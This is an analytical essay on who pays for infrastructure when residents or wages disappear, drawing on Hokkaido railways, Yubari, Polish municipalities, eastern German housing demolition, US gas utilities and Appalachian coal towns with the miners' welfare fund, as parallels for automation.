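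The Rumoi line shows that depopulation may account for little of a rural railway's lost traffic. The line carried over 2,000 people a day in 1975 and about 145 in fiscal 2018, according to *The Rumoi Main Line Today and Tomorrow*, an article in the city newsletter *Kōhō Rumoi* (2020). In fiscal 2018 the line lost about ¥640 million, or ¥12,000 per passenger per day, according to the article's second part. But the population of Rumoi and neighbouring Mashike fell by only about a third between 1987 and 2015, according to figures in JR Hokkaido's *The Current State of the Rumoi Line* (2015). The periods differ, but that cannot explain such a large gap between the falls in traffic and population. Most of the missing passengers must have switched to cars and to buses on the new expressway.

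Trains still run on the eight sections being considered for cost-sharing. *How Should We Think About Hokkaido's Railway Network?*, a set of slides by the engineer Kishi (2017), lists each section's finances using JR Hokkaido's data. The losses and the final column below are calculated from his figures.

| Section | Revenue (¥ million) | Cost (¥ million) | Loss (¥ million) | Cost per ¥100 earned |
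|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sekihoku line, Shin-Asahikawa–Abashiri | 1,595 | 5,152 | 3,557 | ¥323 |
| Soya line, Nayoro–Wakkanai | 490 | 3,028 | 2,538 | ¥618 |
| Senmo line, Higashi-Kushiro–Abashiri | 351 | 1,969 | 1,618 | ¥561 |
| Nemuro line, Takikawa–Furano | 130 | 1,313 | 1,183 | ¥1,010 |
| Muroran line, Numanohata–Iwamizawa | 129 | 1,245 | 1,116 | ¥965 |
| Nemuro line, Kushiro–Nemuro | 258 | 1,334 | 1,076 | ¥517 |
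| Furano line, Furano–Asahikawa | 364 | 1,321 | 957 | ¥363 |
| Hidaka line, Tomakomai–Mukawa | 63 | 505 | 442 | ¥802 |

Together the eight sections earned ¥3.4 billion and cost ¥15.9 billion. Fares would have had to rise almost fivefold to cover the cost, even if no passengers had stopped riding. JR Hokkaido raised its ordinary fares by 15.7% in 2019, but it expected the increase to bring in only about ¥4 billion a year across its whole network.

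Someone else therefore had to pay, but for ten years the company, the municipalities and the national government have failed to agree on who. *On Improving JR Hokkaido's Management* (2018), a summary published by Kagawa prefecture, describes a national package of more than ¥40 billion over two years. Some of the money was for little-used lines, on condition that local governments contributed a similar amount. JR Hokkaido was to become financially self-sufficient by fiscal 2031. Local governments helped to buy trains and attract tourists, but Hokkaido's prefectural government refused to simply cover the losses, and municipalities said they could hardly afford to. Jiji Press' *Local Lines: Cost-Sharing in Focus* (2022) put the eight lines' loss in fiscal 2021 at a record ¥14.1 billion.

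By 2026 it was about ¥15 billion a year. In practice the national government covers it, as the business magazine FACTA reports in *"We Don't Need JR Hokkaido!"* (2026). National aid to JR Hokkaido for fiscal 2024 to 2026 totals ¥109.2 billion, on condition that the company produces a fundamental plan for the eight lines by March 2027.

On 15 April 2026 JR Hokkaido made a new proposal. According to the *View on JR Hokkaido's Eight-Line Proposal* by the rail union federation JR-Rengo (2026), the company proposes to reorganise services, find enough people to run them, hand assets to municipalities to save property tax, and consider splitting ownership of the track from operation of the trains. Under such a split, a municipality typically owns the track and lets the railway use it free of charge.

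Kishi's figures suggest that this would not have been enough. Maintaining track and other facilities accounted for ¥6.9 billion of the eight lines' costs. If municipalities had taken over all of that cost, the trains would still have lost ¥5.6 billion a year. On every section except the Sekihoku line, revenue did not cover the direct cost of running the trains, such as fuel and crews.

Local opposition defeated the proposal anyway. JR Hokkaido withdrew it in September, according to *"I Will Not Accept Local Payment as a Given"* (Mori, 2026), an interview with a member of parliament who had opposed it from the start. New talks will include the national government. The transport ministry also opened a panel on the future of the national rail network on 29 October (*Secretariat Briefing*, 2026). The eight lines are still open, mainly because nobody has been willing to pay for them permanently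 or to close them.

Freight is another reason to keep some of these lines open. Rail carries about 30% of the farm produce that leaves Hokkaido, much of it potatoes and onions, according to a talk published by the transport research institute JTTRI. But the freight company pays only for the extra wear that its trains cause, under a rule that dates from the break-up of the national railway, so passengers and taxpayers still have to pay almost all the fixed costs.

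### Yubari after its bankruptcy

Yubari, in the mountains of central Hokkaido, had about 117,000 residents in 1960. Its last coal mine closed in 1990, and the city borrowed heavily to turn itself into a resort. In 2007 it came under national supervision with a deficit of about ¥35 billion to pay off, or roughly ¥2.7 million for each of its 13,000 remaining residents.

The city raised taxes and sewer charges, cut its officials' pay and lost about half of them. It replaced its 171-bed hospital with a 19-bed clinic and merged its schools into one elementary school and one junior high school. Around 6,000 people live there now, more than half of them over 65.

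Yubari was losing residents long before the cuts. Its population fell by 12% in the five years to 2005, then by 16% and 19% in the next two five-year periods. Some of that acceleration would have happened without the cuts, because an older town has more deaths and fewer births. The cuts may have added a few percentage points to the decline, which is a much weaker spiral than the one in the invented water network, where a single rise in the bill drove away a fifth of the households.

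In 2016 Yubari's mayor, Naomichi Suzuki, offered to accept the closure of the town's branch line if JR Hokkaido would help pay for better local transport. The town got something in return for a line it would probably have lost anyway. Other municipalities held out longer, and trains ran on the Rumoi line for seven more years.

### Merging utilities, small water systems and compact centres

The national government's main answer to rising water charges is to merge utilities. EY Japan calculated that the average increase would fall from 48% to 38% if each prefecture had only one utility. The calculation only adds together the utilities' revenues and costs. It does not assume that any treatment works would close or that utilities would share staff, so total costs stay the same. The average falls because the 48% figure gives a village utility the same weight as a city's, which lets a few villages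 with very large increases pull it up. Combining those villages with their neighbours reduces their effect on the average. The median increase is 37% with or without mergers.

Merging on these terms makes households in places with cheap water subsidize those in places with expensive water. In Yamaguchi prefecture, the combined utility would charge ¥4,310 a month in 2046. Compared with staying independent, households in the small city of Mine would save ¥4,714 a month, while those in Kudamatsu would pay more than twice as much. A prefecture's plan needs the consent of the municipalities concerned, and Kudamatsu seems to have little reason to give it.

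Real mergers can also save money by closing plants, and EY Japan expects such savings but did not measure them. Kagawa prefecture has already combined its utilities into one, yet its forecast rise is 59%, among the highest in the country. This is weak evidence against merging, because EY Japan's method exaggerates the rise for any utility that has recently invested more than usual.

Small local systems do the opposite, at least physically. Suppose ten households live at the end of a main that would cost ¥500 million to replace, or ¥50 million per household. A small treatment unit on a nearby stream or regular tanker deliveries could be far cheaper. Either option would also turn much of a fixed cost into one that falls as people leave, since the town can remove the unit or stop the deliveries when the last household goes. The difficulty is finding somebody to clean the filters and test the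 water in a hamlet where most residents may be over seventy. Government subsidies also encouraged small rural systems to merge into larger utilities until fiscal 2016.

The most ambitious remedy is to bring residents closer together. Since 2014 Japanese municipalities have been able to designate areas where they want housing, clinics and shops to concentrate. They can offer subsidies inside these areas, and developers have to notify the city if they want to build larger housing developments outside them, but nobody has to move. Toyama, a city on the Sea of Japan coast and the best-known example, improved its trams and subsidised homes near the stops. The share of residents living close to frequent public transport rose from 28% in 2005 to a little under 40% about fifteen years later, but most residents still live farther away, and the city has to maintain their pipes too.

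Yubari could go further because it owned much of the old miners' housing. As landlord, it could move tenants from half-empty blocks into fuller ones, an option a town doesn't have when residents own their homes. It also built new homes in a central district. Eastern German cities had already combined this kind of relocation with demolition on a much larger scale.

### Poland has the same problem with less distance

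About 70% of Polish municipalities have lost population since 2004, according to a Polish Economic Institute report described in Rzeczpospolita's *Samorządy już płacą za kryzys demograficzny* (2026). The newspaper writes that their revenue falls faster than their spending, but the institute says only that revenue grows more slowly while the cost of services per resident rises. In a quarter of municipalities, administration, schools and social assistance already cost more than all the revenue the municipality raises itself.

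The institute compared spending per resident in the municipalities that shrank most with spending in those that grew. Between 2015 and 2024 it rose faster in the shrinking municipalities, by 99% for social assistance, 84% for administration and 19% for education. A plausible reason for the difference between administration and education is that a municipality can merge two half-empty classes more easily than it can shrink the mayor's office. Social assistance per resident rises because young people leave first, and the people who stay are older and need more help.

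### Why automation would be harder

Even so, a place needs fewer services when people leave, and most of the Japanese remedies rely on this. Yubari could merge its schools because it had fewer children, and JR Hokkaido could replace the Rumoi trains with buses because a few buses could carry the 145 passengers a day. In a town where people had lost their incomes to automation but stayed, closing schools and clinics would cause far more hardship. People without jobs would no longer need to commute, but they would still have to get to the doctor. Of the remedies above, only merging providers would work equally well in such a town, because it changes who pays and does not depend on there being less to maintain.

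Hokkaido's trains also depend on taxpayers in the rest of Japan, most of whom still earn wages or live on pensions funded by other people's wages. If wages fell nationwide, the national government would need another source of revenue to rescue any region's railway.

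## Empty housing in eastern Germany after 1990

Around 2000, more than a million flats in eastern Germany stood empty, according to the federal and state governments' 2012 report, *Bund-Länder-Bericht zum Programm Stadtumbau Ost*. The magazine Bauwelt puts the number at 1.3 million, a sixth of the region's housing. Many of these flats were stranded assets, because their owners still owed money on buildings that brought in little rent.

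### Why the flats were empty

After reunification in 1990, much of eastern Germany's industry collapsed, unemployment soared and many people moved west. But this explains only part of the vacancy. *Altschuldenhilfe und Stadtumbau* (Simons, Baba and Kröger, 2010), a study for the federal building ministry, points out that the number of households in the east, excluding Berlin, rose from 6.04 million in 1992 to 6.4 million in 2000. Households were getting smaller, so a shrinking population needed more flats.

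The supply of housing grew even faster. Investors expected a boom and the government offered them tax breaks, so in the 1990s builders completed over 693,000 new flats and made another 83,000 available by renovating and converting old buildings. This gave tenants somewhere else to go, and vacancy in the flats of municipal housing companies and cooperatives rose from 3.5% in 1994 to 16.2% in 2002. Without the overbuilding, the loss of jobs would have left far fewer flats empty.

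### How empty flats used up the money for occupied ones

Some of the owners' debts dated from communist times. East Germany had financed housing with loans that its very low rents could never repay. After reunification these loans became real debts of the municipal companies and cooperatives that took over the buildings. *Positionspapier für die AG "Kommunale Altschulden"* (2018), a paper by the housing companies' national association, GdW, lobbying for more relief, puts the debts at DM 36 billion in 1990. Interest averaged 11.5%, and by 1993 the total had reached DM 52 billion, or about €27 billion. Some companies would have needed a monthly rent of DM 12 per square metre to keep up with the payments, but the average rent in late 1991 was DM 2, even after the first increase in over forty years.

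In 1994 a federal fund took over most debt above DM 150 (€77) per square metre. This removed about €14 billion but left the owners owing about €12 billion. They also borrowed heavily for renovation because they expected rents to rise sharply.

Simons and colleagues describe the monthly finances of a typical unrenovated block of 40 flats. Tenants pay €3 per square metre in rent. Upkeep and administration cost €1.20 per square metre whether or not anyone lives there. An empty flat costs the owner another €1 for things like insurance and some of the heating, which a tenant would otherwise cover. If v is the share of flats that are empty, then

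surplus per square metre = €3 × (1 − v) − €1.20 − €1 × v

A full block earns a surplus of €1.80 per square metre before loan payments, which falls to €1.00 if a fifth of the flats are empty. Payments on the old debt after the 1994 relief came to about DM 1, or €0.51, so the money left for other loans and improvements falls from €1.29 to €0.49. At 45% vacancy the block earns no surplus, and the loan payments have to come out of rents from the owner's other buildings.

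Unlike a water utility, a landlord in eastern Germany who lost tenants had little chance of charging the rest more, because a tenant who faced a large increase could move into one of the many empty flats nearby. Landlords therefore bore most of the loss at first, and by 2000 many people feared a wave of insolvencies.

### Paying owners to demolish

In 2002 the federal and state governments started Stadtumbau Ost ("urban restructuring east"), a programme to demolish surplus housing and improve the districts worth keeping. They split the cost of demolition equally and paid up to €70 per square metre. This normally covered the whole cost, which rarely exceeded €60. Towns paid nothing towards demolition, but they paid a third of the cost of improvements such as new squares and parks.

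Under a separate rule, the federal government would take over about €70 of a company's old debt for each square metre the company demolished, if it was in financial danger and at least 15% of its flats were empty.

Owners needed this incentive because emptying a building is expensive. They spent an average of €6,000 per household on moving the remaining tenants, mostly on fitting out the new flat to match the old one. A tenant who had tiled his own bathroom, for example, got a newly tiled bathroom. Simons and colleagues calculate that emptying the typical block would normally make financial sense only once about 60% of it was vacant. Debt relief lowered that threshold to about 45%, so owners acted years earlier.

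*Gemeinsame Evaluierung der Programme Stadtumbau Ost und Stadtumbau West* (Buhtz, Gerth and colleagues, 2017), an official evaluation, reports that owners had demolished about 338,000 flats by the end of 2014. The federal government spent €540 million on demolition up to 2011. With the states' equal share, this comes to about €3,900 for each flat the programme demolished in those years. Debt relief cost about €4,000 per flat. The public therefore paid roughly €8,000 per demolished flat, on top of the earlier relief.

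Large housing companies and cooperatives did almost all the demolition. Private landlords, who owned about 80% of the old buildings in town centres, hardly took part, though they too stood to gain from having fewer flats on the market. From 2012 to 2014 the pace of demolition dropped to less than half that of the previous decade. Buhtz and colleagues attribute this partly to the end of debt relief and partly to the remaining vacant flats being scattered across many buildings.

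### What happened to vacancy and rents

In the housing companies' own flats, vacancy fell from 16.2% in 2002 to 8.3% in 2010. The results for other owners are less clear. Buhtz and colleagues report that vacancy across all housing in the participating towns fell from 16.0% in 2002 to 9.2% in 2011, but only the second figure comes from a census, so some of the fall may reflect a change in counting. The same comparison shows a fall of seven percentage points in Saxony's participating towns, while the state's own figures show a fall from 13.4% in 2000 to only 12.7% in 2010.

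Demolition removed empty flats, but further population loss and new building often created others. Frankfurt an der Oder, on the Polish border, demolished 22% of its flats and still had a vacancy rate of 9.3%. Görlitz, farther south, demolished 8% and had almost 20% vacancy.

The demolitions probably had little effect on rents. The companies' average monthly rent rose from €4.14 per square metre in 2003 to €4.45 in 2008, but rents and vacancy had both been rising before the demolitions. Simons and colleagues suspect that the companies refused to let flats below a certain rent, even if that left some empty. Lower interest rates did more than debt relief to save the companies from insolvency, cutting their costs by €375 million a year, compared with about €75 million from debt relief.

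Demolition may have slowed the cycle in which departures cause more departures. In the towns that Simons and colleagues studied, the districts with most of the demolition had been losing residents to other parts of town. These losses fell by an average of 60% between 1998 and 2009. This is weak evidence that half-empty blocks had been driving some neighbours away, because the losses might have slowed anyway once the people most eager to move had gone.

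### Pipes that are too large for the people left

Removing a block takes customers off the water network but does not necessarily make the network shorter. If a district uses half as much water, the water stays in the same main twice as long, which gives bacteria more time to grow. In sewers, slow, shallow flow lets solids settle. The deposits can clog the pipe, and as they rot they give off hydrogen sulphide, the gas that led to the collapse in Yashio.

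Utilities can flush the pipes, but this takes staff and clean water that no customer has bought. A narrower pipe would solve the problem permanently, but somebody would have to pay for it when the old one might still last for decades. At half the flow, a full pipe needs only 71% of its original diameter to restore the old speed, because speed depends on the pipe's cross-sectional area. Both options raise charges while fewer people share them.

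Where nobody had plans for the land, towns mostly left pipes in the ground rather than moving them or digging them up. On some estates the pipes ran through the cellars, so removing one block could cut off the next. In Halle-Neustadt, a large estate of prefabricated blocks, new drinking-water pipes had to go outside the buildings. Housing companies sometimes paid tens of thousands of euros to reroute heating pipes, or compensated utilities for ending long-term supply contracts early.

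Stadtumbau Ost paid for little of this. From 2006 to 2011 the federal government spent €69 million on shrinking or adapting infrastructure, mostly buildings such as schools and nurseries. Owners preferred to demolish single blocks, often because neighbouring blocks still had too many tenants. That made estates greener and less crowded, but Simons and colleagues warn that further thinning could leave too few residents to keep up the infrastructure. Towns would then have to clear whole areas and reconsider whether they could provide services everywhere.

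### Who pays for a network that customers leave

American gas utilities offer more direct evidence on who bears stranded costs. *Who Will Pay for Legacy Utility Costs?* (Davis and Hausman, 2021) compares utilities that gained customers with utilities that lost them to predict what will happen as households switch from gas to electricity. The data covered more than 1,000 utilities over about twenty years, according to a presentation by Hausman (2021). The shrinking utilities lost customers mainly because people moved away or out to the suburbs.

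The utilities laid new pipes when they grew but rarely removed any when they shrank. Their revenue fell by a smaller percentage than their customer numbers, which suggests the remaining customers paid higher bills.

Hausman's presentation breaks a customer's annual costs into categories and assumes how much of each disappears when the customer leaves. The gas itself costs $312, and all of that disappears. Depreciation of $63 and investors' returns of $105 remain in full, as does half of the $85 for administration. Each departure therefore leaves about $210 a year for others to pay. If x is the share of customers who leave, each remaining customer owes an extra

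$210 × x ÷ (1 − x)

The increase comes to about $23 a year for each remaining customer if a tenth of customers leave, $210 if half do and $1,890 if nine-tenths do. The calculation assumes that regulators let the utility recover the full amount, and it leaves out pipe maintenance, which would probably add to the increase.

Half of the $210 is profit for investors on pipes that have lost their customers. Regulators could make investors give up some of this profit, but they have not always thought the law allowed it. *Gas Customers Pay the Price* (Public Utilities Fortnightly, 1995) reports that when the American gas market opened to competition, state regulators believed they could not make shareholders bear any of the transition costs.

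The usual argument for charging customers is that the utility had a legal duty to serve them and built its network to do so. Rose (1996), writing about electricity, thinks this misrepresents the original bargain, and that a duty to serve does not oblige customers to cover whatever the utility spent. He also points out that utilities may have overspent. If they can recover all their costs from customers, they have less reason to spend carefully in the future.

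Davis and Hausman discuss a third option, paying the fixed costs from taxes. Germany did something similar for housing. The government took over part of the old debts instead of cancelling them, so the banks still got their money. Demolishing a building that secured a loan also required the bank's approval. Simons and colleagues argue that a bank should agree, since vacancy has already destroyed the building's value. When several banks had claims on the same company, however, some demanded other buildings as security before they would agree. These demands delayed demolitions but seldom stopped them.

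The housing companies are still trying to shift more of the cost to taxpayers. Their association in Saxony, vdw Sachsen, asks the government to cancel the remaining old debts and compensate companies for what they have already repaid. The request appears in *Vollständiger Erlass der Altschulden*, an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register that was current in June 2026.

### Demolishing what a city might need again

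Leipzig had fewer than 500,000 residents in 2000 and now has more than 600,000. A planner who extrapolated from the 1990s would have removed housing that people later wanted. Leipzig demolished some of its surplus housing, but it also encouraged temporary uses such as "guardian houses", empty old buildings that people could use cheaply if they looked after them.

Berlin made a similar mistake on a small scale. Owners in its Marzahn-Hellersdorf district demolished 4,200 flats under the programme, and between 2002 and 2006 the city removed 37 schools and 44 nurseries in Marzahn alone. Berlin had a housing shortage by 2016, when Buhtz and colleagues wrote their evaluation.

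Keeping an empty building can be cheap. A fully vacant block typically costs its owner about €0.30 per square metre a month, so demolition at €60 per square metre costs as much as leaving it closed for almost 17 years. A closed building decays and is unpleasant for the neighbours, but it can reopen if people return. Stadtumbau Ost encouraged demolition by paying owners to demolish and, at first, offering debt relief only for demolished flats. From 2005 it also paid to protect old buildings from decay. In Glaucha, a run-down district of Halle, the programme committed almost €2 million to securing 34 of them, on condition that the owners renovated within five years.

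Most shrinking towns will not regrow like Leipzig. In 2017, almost a third of eastern housing companies had a vacancy rate of at least 10%, according to GdW. But towns that will regrow and towns that won't can look alike when they have to choose.

### If the tenants stay but have no wages

A tenant who pays nothing costs the owner of the typical block at least as much as an empty flat, because the owner loses the rent and has to cover the running costs, including any water and heat the tenant uses. The surplus therefore disappears once about 45% of tenants stop paying, just as it does when 45% of flats are empty.

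But the owner can no longer solve the problem by closing the building if all 40 households still live there, because they would need 40 flats elsewhere. When 18 of the 40 flats are empty, the remaining 22 households can move to another half-empty block. Evicting households that cannot pay helps only if others can, and few people may be able to in a region where most have lost their wages.

An owner in this position would do better to cut the rent. Any tenant who covers the running costs saves the owner €1 per square metre compared with an empty flat. A closed block costs €0.30 and an open one €1.20 in upkeep and administration, so a full block is worth keeping open if its tenants pay their running costs and €0.90 in rent, which is 70% below the normal rent. This assumes that the land has no better use, which was true of most demolition sites in eastern Germany but might not be if a company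 wanted the plot for a data centre.

Such a rent would leave nothing to repay the bank. The bank could seize the building, but could sell it only to someone who expected to collect the same low rents. It would probably do better to postpone the payments or press the government to help. The low rent would also make it hard for the owner to pay for a new roof, and the owner could save money for years by putting off the repair. Vacancy at least gives an owner a reason to move the tenants into the best buildings and maintain those.

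Germany already has a way to prevent this, because the state pays the reasonable housing costs of people on basic income support. The federal government covers up to 74% of the bill, according to the Social Democrats' parliamentary group (SPD-Bundestagsfraktion). Landlords can therefore rely on rent from unemployed tenants, which is probably one reason owners in eastern Germany worried much more about empty flats than about jobless tenants. The arrangement would survive automation only if the government could replace the wage taxes that help fund it.

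In East Germany before 1990, buildings were full but rents did not cover their costs. Rents were low because of state policy rather than because tenants lacked jobs, but the effect on upkeep was much the same. The state built new estates on credit while the old town centres decayed, and by reunification many flats in those centres were uninhabitable. Between 1990 and 2008, housing companies in the east invested almost €77 billion in renovation and new building.

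## Appalachian coal towns after the mines were mechanised

Between 1950 and 1970, American soft-coal mines cut two-thirds of their jobs and raised their output by 17%. Eastern Germany had lost its factories and the jobs in them, but the coal industry survived with fewer workers. In much of Appalachia, the mountain region where most of the miners lived, coal companies had also built the houses, water systems and clinics. The coal towns are therefore the closest historical parallel to an economy in which employers no longer need workers.

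### Why coal companies built towns

McDowell County, at the southern tip of West Virginia, had 3,078 residents in 1880. After the railway reached its coal in the early 1890s, the mines needed thousands of workers, and there were hardly any towns to house them. *Deindustrialization and the Decline of Community in the Coalfields* (Myers, 2008) describes how companies recruited black workers from the South and immigrants from southern and eastern Europe, and built towns for them. By 1910 the county had almost 48,000 people. Close to 98% of miners in southern West Virginia lived in company towns.

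Owning the houses gave a company power over its workers, because a miner who lost his job also lost his home. Companies evicted miners they suspected of supporting a union. But miners also moved to towns with higher pay and better houses. To keep them, the larger companies had added baths, electricity, cinemas and baseball fields by the mid-1920s. Smaller companies could not afford these and struggled to hold on to their workers.

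The company provided the capital and organised the repairs, while miners covered some of the running costs through rent and a regular fee for the company doctor, which the company took out of their wages. Both sources of money depended on the miner having a job.

### What the 1947 survey found

In 1946 a national coal strike led President Truman to seize the mines. The government's settlement with the union included a survey of housing, sanitation and medical care in the coalfields. Sobocinski (2021) recounts in *Winning Hearts and Mines* how Rear Admiral Joel Boone, a navy doctor, sent out five teams, each with a medical officer and an engineer. They visited 260 of the country's more than 8,000 soft-coal mines, in 22 states. Boone's report appeared in 1947, when the industry still employed over 400,000 miners.

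Even then, the companies often provided very poor services. The survey judged three-quarters of coalfield hospitals inadequate, according to Southern Exposure's *The Rise and Fall of the UMW Fund*. Southern Appalachia had too few doctors, many of them badly trained, and almost no specialists. A photograph by the survey team, held by the National Archives with its original caption, shows a woman in Bell County, Kentucky, collecting washing water from a stream that privies drained into. A dead animal lay about fifteen feet upstream. The company had abandoned the mine there after an explosion, but people still lived beside it.

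Conditions differed widely even within one county. Engel (2015), in *Now Mining Coal is for the Big Boys*, compares the camps of Tazewell County, Virginia, just across the state line from McDowell. Jewell Ridge had painted houses, pavements and planted trees. Red Ash lay along a creek that often flooded, and a former resident remembered snow blowing into the houses there at night. Engel also cautions that the survey applied urban standards to a region where some farms were worse off than the camps.

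The survey shows that many coal companies needed miners badly and still didn't give them clean water. This weakens one part of the argument made by Kulveit and colleagues and by Drago and Laine, who expect people to lose services when employers stop needing them. Myers quotes a miner who said the company worried more about its mules than its men, because it had to buy a new mule but could always hire another man. Most of the better towns belonged to rich companies that had to compete for workers. In the worst camps, residents had few services to lose when the company left.

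### Coal output recovered, but jobs did not

Miners used to undercut the coal, blast it down and shovel it into cars by hand. Loading machines replaced the shovelling, and in the 1950s companies introduced continuous miners, machines that cut and load coal in one operation. The following figures come from the National Mining Association's *Growth of the Bituminous Coal Mining Industry in the United States* (2016).

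| Year | Output (million tons) | Miners | Tons per miner per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 516.3 | 415,582 | 6.77 |
| 1955 | 464.6 | 225,093 | 9.84 |
| 1960 | 415.5 | 169,400 | 12.83 |
| 1965 | 512.1 | 133,732 | 17.52 |
| 1970 | 602.9 | 140,140 | 18.84 |

Coal mines lost 246,000 jobs between 1950 and 1960, partly because customers were switching to oil and gas. The fall in output would have eliminated about 81,000 jobs if each miner had gone on producing as much as in 1950. The other two-thirds of the losses came from higher productivity, as companies bought machines and closed their least efficient mines.

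The 1960s are a cleaner example of automation. Output rose by half between 1961 and 1970, while the number of miners fell by 7%.

Miners who kept their jobs generally did well. They worked an average of 228 days in 1970, up from 183 in 1950. *American coal miner*, a report on living conditions in 1979, found that the typical working miner had joined the local middle class and had much better health care than in 1947. But the report concentrates on miners with jobs. Many of those without jobs had left, and most of those who left McDowell County went to the Midwest or Maryland to look for work. Emigration left the coal towns with fewer people they could not employ. Moving away would help much less if machines took over most work everywhere.

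### Companies sold the houses, but nobody wanted the water systems

Once a mine needed fewer workers, its owner had less reason to be their landlord. Jewell Ridge started selling its houses in the 1950s, and the owner of Amonate, another camp in Tazewell County, sold many of its houses in the early 1960s through an estate agent. At Nellis, in West Virginia, the mine shut in the 1950s and the company sold the town to a property firm, which resold the houses to miners, according to the National Coal Heritage Area. Elsewhere, companies tore the houses down.

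Buyers gained security, since a company could no longer evict them, but they took on the upkeep. One family at Jewell Ridge had paid $22 a month in rent with electricity included. After they bought the house, they got a separate $8 electricity bill, which seemed outrageous to them. A resident of Amonate told Engel that the company had kept everything in repair and that houses ran down after people bought them.

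The company could usually find a buyer for a house, because it was worth something to the family living there. A water system was harder to sell, because a buyer would have to recover the fixed costs of the pumps and treatment plant from households that had just lost their wages. Some companies simply left. West Virginia Public Broadcasting's *Coal's Legacy in Appalachia* (2017) reports on Garwood, a former company town whose water system the Environmental Protection Agency labelled "intractable", meaning that no one is responsible for its upkeep. One resident regularly brought her neighbours donated bottled water. In the same county, a volunteer, Charles "Pat" Parker, had spent years helping to restore water supplies, often in the middle of the night.

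Having an owner does not guarantee safe water either. Martin County, Kentucky, has a public water district, yet its customers had been receiving notices about high levels of contaminants since 2002.

### How miners got a royalty on every ton

The United Mine Workers of America had accepted mechanisation since the early 1900s. John L. Lewis, its president from 1920 to 1960, believed that the industry had too many mines and too many miners. He wanted high, uniform wages that would force companies to buy machines or close. In 1923 the editor of the union's journal wrote that this would mean shutting 4,000 mines and sending 200,000 miners to other industries.

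In return, Lewis asked the mine operators in 1945 for a royalty of 5 cents on each ton of coal to pay for his members' health care. The next year he asked for a 7% payroll tax instead. According to the writer Curtis Seltzer, whom Myers quotes, a payroll tax would have given the union a reason to resist machines, because each lost job would have reduced the money for benefits. A royalty made the benefits depend on output, so the union gained when machines produced more coal.

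The operators refused both proposals, but the government granted a 5-cent royalty when it settled the 1946 strike. It also set up a separate medical fund, which Sobocinski says drew on deductions from wages. In 1947 the operators agreed to merge the two into a Welfare and Retirement Fund with a 10-cent royalty. The royalty had reached 20 cents by early 1950 and 40 cents by October 1952. It stayed at 40 cents into the 1960s and reached 82 cents in 1974, according to West Virginia University's *United Mine Workers of America, Health and Retirement Funds, Records*.

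In 1949, when coal was selling badly, the operators stopped paying and the Fund went bankrupt. A new contract in 1950 revived it. The contract did not mention machines, but Myers describes an implied understanding that the union would not fight them. Delegates at the union's conventions discussed unemployment pay and shorter working days to spread the remaining work, but the leadership pressed for neither.

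The union's remaining members also gained from the royalty as the workforce shrank. At 40 cents a ton, it would have raised about $500 per working miner on the industry's 1950 output and about $1,700 on its 1970 output. Myers also links the royalty to the Fund's poor record on workplace safety, because the trustees saw safety measures as a constraint on the production that funded all their work.

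### What the Fund paid for

The Fund paid pensions, supported widows and covered medical care. Its doctors started by searching the coalfields for disabled miners, some of whom had been bedridden for years, and took them to leading rehabilitation centres by chartered plane and railway carriage. By the end of 1955 the Fund had provided rehabilitation to 97,000 men. About 27,000 of them returned to some kind of work, though only 6,500 went back to mining.

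At first the Fund let miners choose any doctor and paid the fees. After its staff found unnecessary operations and inflated bills, it helped set up clinics with doctors on salaries or monthly retainers, and required a specialist's approval before a patient went to hospital. Local medical societies opposed these changes. Doctors at one clinic in Russellton, Pennsylvania, could not get permission to treat patients at local hospitals until 1965, thirteen years after they first tried.

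The Fund also used a levy on coal to build ten hospitals in Kentucky, West Virginia and Virginia, which opened between December 1955 and May 1956. They were better than any the coal companies had provided for miners, with modern equipment and large outpatient departments in places that had previously had almost no specialist care.

The Fund did much less for the towns' other infrastructure. It left housing, water supply and sewage to public health departments, which Southern Exposure describes as mostly inadequate.

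### Why the Fund could not keep its hospitals

The hospitals opened just before the coal market slumped. National output fell by a fifth between 1956 and 1961, so even if every mine had paid 40 cents a ton, royalties would have dropped from about $200 million to $161 million. The hospitals' costs did not fall proportionally. Fewer and fewer of their patients belonged to the Fund, because so many miners had lost their jobs.

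The Fund's income probably fell by more than national coal output, because only companies that had signed the union contract owed the royalty. Southern Exposure reports 200,000 union miners in 1955 and 90,000 in the early 1960s, which means their share of the industry's workforce fell from almost 90% to a little over 60%. If union mines' share of output had fallen equally fast, the Fund's income would have dropped by over a third between 1955 and 1962, while national output dropped by only 9%. The actual loss was probably smaller, since many non-union mines were small and produced less coal per worker.

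Mines could save money by staying outside the union contract. In 1952 the royalty alone came to 8% of the average price of coal, and non-union mines could also pay lower wages. R.C. Baldwin, whom Engel interviewed, loaded coal by hand at a small leased mine in 1960 for 80 cents per one-ton car, so a royalty of 40 cents a ton would have equalled half his pay. He did not join the union until a large mine hired him seven years later.

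Even operators who had signed did not always pay. The Fund sued one contractor for royalties on coal mined between May 1954 and January 1959. In another case, an appeal court ruled for the Fund against the coal operator F. Arnold Lowry. Suing debtors one at a time was slow, and in 1962 the Fund began to deny benefits to miners whose employers were behind on their payments.

On one day in 1960, the Fund cancelled the health cards of 35,000 miners who had been out of work for more than a year, according to Southern Exposure. Thousands of widows and other dependants lost theirs too. Mechanised mines were still paying royalties, but much of the benefit now went to the people who still had jobs.

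Mismanagement later worsened the Fund's shortage, long after the Fund had given up its hospitals. Tony Boyle, who took over as the union's trustee in 1969, kept between $14 million and $75 million of the Fund's money in a union-controlled bank, where it earned no interest. Even the larger sum would have earned less than $4 million a year at 5%, so this scandal was not the main reason for the shortage.

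The Fund put its hospitals up for sale in 1962. The United Presbyterian Church's Board of National Missions bought them for $8 million, almost all of it federal money. In 1963 they passed to Appalachian Regional Hospitals, a non-profit company the board had set up. State aid then helped pay for patients who could not afford treatment, although neither the state nor the federal government had offered the Fund such help. Miners went on strike against the sale but did not stop it. According to Southern Exposure, the Fund might have kept the hospitals if Medicare and Medicaid, which Congress created in 1965, had existed sooner.

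### A levy on output compared with a levy on wages

Suppose every mine had paid 40 cents a ton from 1950 onwards. In the first year this would have raised $207 million. An average miner produced 6.77 tons a day, so a levy of $2.71 for each day of work would have raised the same amount. Later on, the two levies would have differed by

revenue from the daily levy ÷ revenue from the royalty = 6.77 ÷ tons per miner per day

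In 1960 the royalty would have raised $166 million and the daily levy $88 million. In 1970 the royalty would have raised $241 million, more than at the start, and the daily levy only $87 million. A percentage payroll tax would have benefited from rising wages, but daily pay would have had to increase 2.8-fold by 1970 for the tax to match the royalty.

A payroll tax also gives employers a reason to replace workers with machines by raising the cost of labour. A royalty doesn't, because it costs the same whether workers or machines dig the coal. The union, by contrast, had more reason to welcome machines under the royalty.

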